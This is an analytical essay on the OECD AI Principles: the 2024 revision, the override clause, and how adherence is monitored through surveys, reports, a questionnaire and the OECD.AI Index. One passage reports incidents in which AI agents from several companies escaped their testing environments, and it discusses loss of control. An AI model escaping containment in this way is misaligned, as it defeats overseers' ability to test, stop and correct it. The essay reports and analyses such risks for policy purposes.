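Freedom of expression is a different kind of limit, because it protects the public from an overly broad reading of the duty. Without it, a government could cite the Principles while suppressing its critics' statements as disinformation. The OECD argues that the two aims support each other, since freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information. They can still conflict, because a filter strict enough to catch most false claims will also remove some true ones. The Principles contain no rule for deciding how many such removals are acceptable.

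The revision addressed few of Roger Clarke's 2019 objections to the wording. AI actors still only "commit to" transparency. The revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", but companies still need to provide only a "capacity" for it. The "state of the art" qualifier remains in three of the five values-based principles. It no longer appears in Principle 1.4, but only because the traceability clause that contains it moved to 1.5.

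### Tangible and hypothetical risks

*Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's 2024 post defending the update, says the Principles address tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which it leaves to separate work on likely future developments. The OECD had begun such work in April 2023, when it formed an expert group on AI futures. The group's co-chairs include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his concern with the long-term control of AI. The OECD's summary of the group's first meeting notes that few international efforts were looking at the technology's future.

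This division of labour does not fit the override clause. In early 2024 loss of control was a standard example of a hypothetical AI risk, and the OECD gives it as the reason for the clause in its report. The post is also inconsistent on this point, since it also presents the Principles as a way to "anticipate and mitigate future risks".

The post's claim that hypothetical scenarios belong elsewhere is wrong as an account of how the clause came about. One can still defend the post by separating the clause from its motive. The clause does not mention loss of control, and an off switch is useful against a malfunction today, whatever one believes about future systems. It is fair to read the text this way, as the OECD turning a speculative worry into an ordinary safety requirement.

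Events have since weakened the distinction. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, appeared on the same blog on 4 December 2026. It begins with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Such an escape is a real failure of control, though it doesn't necessarily mean that nobody can stop the agent.

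Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé separate risk from uncertainty. Ordinary risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and for many emerging AI dangers nobody can estimate both with confidence. They advise governments to act before the evidence is conclusive by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. The override clause suits this approach because a company can install a means of stopping a system without first predicting how it will fail. The clause also seems to cover incidents like these. Under 1.4(a), a system should be safe throughout its lifecycle, which the OECD defines to include testing, so the Principles apply to an agent before anyone releases it.

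## How to tell whether governments follow the Principles

The 2024 revision raised expectations of governments and AI actors but did not create an inspectorate. The OECD cannot check for itself what governments do at home, so it relies mainly on their own reports. It uses four instruments to track adherence.

| Instrument | Who supplies the information | Timing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy survey and database | National contact points | Twice a year, starting in 2020 | 70 jurisdictions in January 2024 |
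| Stocktaking reports | The Secretariat, drawing on the database | 2021 and 2023 | Adherents in 2021, countries worldwide in 2023 |
| Questionnaire | Government delegates to the OECD's working party on AI | December 2023 | Adherents that chose to reply |
| OECD.AI Index | The Secretariat, combining existing and new indicators | Yearly, starting in February 2026 | OECD members |

### What governments report

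The OECD invites a contact point in each jurisdiction to fill in a structured survey describing each policy initiative, including details such as its budget and target groups. The answers go into a database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which anyone can search by country or type of policy.

In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, according to the OECD's 2024 Report to Council. The European Union and the 46 countries that then adhered to the Recommendation had supplied 850 of them. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas in 2017 only a few countries had one.

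The database helps show where governments concentrate their efforts. Adherents had reported about 400 initiatives on the digital ecosystem for AI, 290 on research and more than 200 on skills and jobs. These figures add up to more than 850, so one initiative can count towards several recommendations.

Adherents had reported about 18 initiatives each on average, against about seven for the other jurisdictions, but this is weak evidence that the Principles caused any of this activity. Most adherents are rich countries with large administrations, and most were reporting to an organisation they belong to. AI strategies are also spreading without the Recommendation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that the number of countries with a strategy is still growing, particularly among lower-income economies, few of which are adherents.

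The total also grows when more governments start to report, as happened between Perset's counts of 2021 and 2024.

The two stocktaking reports draw on this material. The 2021 report describes how adherents designed and managed their AI policies, with examples for the five recommendations to governments. The 2023 report, which uses initiatives reported up to May of that year, gives examples for all ten Principles and discusses how countries monitor their strategies. The examples are meant to help policymakers learn from one another about what a government can do, but they are a poor guide to what most governments have done.

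The 2024 Report to Council has the same limitation. For each of the ten Principles, the OECD concludes that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents", and it names no government that has fallen behind. It reports only general weaknesses. Few adherents have mapped their national computing capacity and needs, and efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market "appear limited". Information on public funding for AI research is "imprecise and difficult to compare", although spending should be among the easiest things in the Recommendation to measure. Mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies are "still rare".

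Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University had measured that last problem a year earlier. In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, she examined 814 government programmes listed on the Observatory and found that governments had evaluated only four of them. The others may still work well, and many were only a few years old, but neither the OECD nor the public had evaluations to judge them by. She also found discrepancies between what governments had told the OECD and what they published on their own websites.

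Perset advises governments to evaluate a policy experiment before expanding it, but the database cannot meet that standard. She has also pressed for tracking AI incidents, which comes closer to measuring results. The OECD's incident monitor starts from international media reports because many incidents never become public otherwise. It can reveal harm that happened despite a policy, but its counts depend on press coverage, so a country may have few recorded incidents because it has fewer reporters.

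### A bill, an order and a directive

A policy that a government reports may not be in force. The OECD's 2024 report cites Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as evidence for four Principles: human rights and democratic values, transparency, accountability, and the policy environment. In one passage, the OECD writes that the proposed act "ensures accountability" through documentation, but a bill has no legal force until it becomes law.

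The Canadian government introduced this proposed act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act was part of the same bill and lapsed too, but the OECD's report lists it among Canada's transparency measures without the word "proposed".

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making was in force, and it requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. But the directive applies only to government, while the bill would have covered private companies. A reader who relied on the report's Canadian examples would therefore have overestimated how much Canadian law required of business.

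The American case is different because the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 was in force when the OECD cited it. The 2024 report uses the order as evidence on regulation, intellectual property and the treatment of workers. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. Federal agencies had already carried out many of its instructions. Stanford HAI says federal policy has since shifted towards deregulation, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

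Neither country broke the Recommendation, which does not require any particular law, and both remain adherents. The OECD was not wrong to mention a pending bill and a recent order in April 2024. But a count of initiatives gives a draft the same weight as a rule that officials apply every day, and a review every five years can be out of date within months. Judging a policy requires knowing at least whether it is in force and whether anyone has measured its effects.

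The OECD has found a similar gap in digital government, which has been measured for longer. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, the OECD's study of 36 members and eight candidates for membership found that countries tend to do better at setting strategy than at implementation and monitoring. The study does not test the AI Principles, but it suggests that a national AI strategy is a poor guide to what ministries do.

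### What adherents said about their difficulties

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its working party on AI to gather information that the database could not provide. The OECD asked about obstacles to implementation, whether the Principles were still relevant and how governments had publicised them. It also asked about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, using questions from an earlier G7 survey.

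Most adherents reported benefits from the Recommendation, and a few were neutral. Some had trouble carrying it out. Their main difficulty was turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the text is so general and covers so much, a flexibility that the OECD defends as a strength. They also said they lacked technical knowledge and money.

Several adherents said the Principles might not be enough without additional measures such as regulation. One adherent thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the Principles are, especially against the risks of the most advanced systems. Others asked for technical standards, training for officials, help with drafting policies, and a way to monitor and benchmark progress.

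The OECD has since supplied some of this. Adherents had asked for guidance on due diligence, and the OECD (2026) scheduled it for release on 19 February 2026, the same day as the Index. The OECD had also launched an AI Policy Toolkit by June. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the toolkit offers policy options and real examples for different national contexts, to help governments put the principles into practice. It responds directly to the main complaint in the questionnaire, but it is only advice, which governments can ignore.

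The questionnaire is less representative than the report's wording suggests. The OECD writes that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI. But the note under the chart of risks gives only seven respondents out of 47 adherents, counting the EU, so "most" could mean as few as four governments. The chart of opportunities has 17 respondents. The report gives no number of replies for the questions about implementation.

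Seven could be a slip for seventeen, since both charts come from the same questionnaire. The French version, the OECD's *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre de la Recommandation de l'OCDE* (2024), also has *dix-sept* and *sept*, which rules out a typing error confined to the English file. But the French text is a translation from English and would have carried over a mistake in the original. Even 17 replies would be little more than a third of adherents.

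The small number of respondents matters because the OECD used their answers. In proposing the clause on misinformation, its 2024 report cites adherents' policy priorities and refers to a chart number that does not exist in the document. The intended chart is most likely the one on risks, which had seven respondents. The case for the clause did not depend on the chart alone, since the G7 had named the same priority, but support among adherents was more limited than a reader would assume.

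### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index is the first instrument that lets the OECD compare countries on a common scale. It is a composite indicator, meaning it combines many measurements into summary scores. The OECD (2026) built it from 28 AI-specific indicators, grouped into five components, one for each recommendation to governments, from research funding to international co-operation.

Each component has sub-components, each with one or more indicators. Some indicators already existed on the Observatory, and the OECD developed others for the Index. In 2024 it planned to base the Index partly on the policy database, in which case some of the Index would still rely on what governments say about themselves.

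Anyone who builds an index of this kind first harmonises data from different sources and estimates missing values. They then normalise the indicators, which means converting sums of money, percentages and yes-or-no answers to a common scale. Finally, they choose how much weight to give each indicator and add up the results.

Which country ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for research and 0.3 for governance, while country B scores 0.55 for both. With equal weights, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If governance counts double, A falls to 0.50, below B, although neither country has changed any policy. The OECD tested how sensitive its results were to such choices, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the technical paper.

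The main result in the same summary is that scores for 2023 and 2024 differ markedly between countries and between components. A country can therefore be strong in one area and weak in another, which an overall score would hide. Ministers adopted the revised Principles in May 2024, so the first edition's scores are closer to a baseline than to a measure of the revision's effects.

The OECD says the Index supports monitoring of the Recommendation but is not a ranking or an "absolute measure of implementation". It updates the Index every year and warns that the indicators and data may change between editions, so a higher score may not mean that a country has improved. This seriously limits the Index's use for tracking progress, which is one of its stated purposes.

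The Index is also narrower than the OECD first intended. On an earlier project page, *AI Index*, the OECD said the framework would be based on all ten Principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review. The finished Index came out almost two years after that review and covers only the 38 OECD members. It leaves out adherents such as Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, though the OECD hopes to add them as comparable data become available.

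The more serious gap is that the Index has no component for any of the five values-based principles, which make up the other half of the text. A government could score well on research spending and on training engineers while its police used a system that nobody could challenge.

The 2024 clauses on overriding a system, information integrity and misinformation all belong to that half, so they fall into this gap too. An indicator of national AI rules might pick them up indirectly, for instance if a country had legislated on synthetic content. But it would show only that the law exists, not whether systems have the working mechanisms recommended in the clauses.

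The choice is practical, because a government knows what it spends on research, but whether AI actors respect human rights or can shut down a faulty system depends on thousands of organisations, most of which report to nobody. The governments being assessed also had a say in the method. The OECD presented the methodology and results five times to its working party on AI, where their delegates sit. This probably improved the data and made the Index more acceptable to them, though it would have been awkward to propose an indicator there that made many of them look bad.

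### Assessments from outside, and reports from companies

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, rates countries on values. Its founder is Marc Rotenberg, formerly of EPIC and the OECD's expert group. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. CAIDP separately assesses whether a country has endorsed the OECD Principles and whether it is implementing them.

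That separation improves on counting adherents, and CAIDP does not depend on government contact points. More than 1,000 participants in its policy clinics, from over 120 countries, contributed to the 2025 edition, which runs to almost 1,500 pages. But deciding whether a country "implements" a general principle takes judgement, and CAIDP campaigns for the policies it rates. Outside assessors also face the same timing problem as the OECD. The ranking that placed Canada among the leaders appeared in April 2025, three months after the Canadian bill lapsed, but it concentrated on 2024, when the bill was still pending.

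The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI. They can voluntarily use it to report how they manage risks under a code of conduct that the G7 endorsed in December 2023. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the first in a series on the submissions, therefore covers those organisations' practices, not whether governments follow the Principles.

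### The next review

The Council originally called for a report on implementation within five years of adoption, and the OECD delivered it in April 2024, about a month early. The next report is due by May 2029, five years after the revision. It will again come from the Digital Policy Committee, which consists of delegates from the governments being reviewed.

By then the committee should have several editions of the Index and many more rounds of the survey, so it will know more about public investment, skills and strategies than it did in 2024. It will need different evidence, such as audits, incident records or tests of deployed systems, to assess adherence to the clauses on overriding systems and protecting information integrity.
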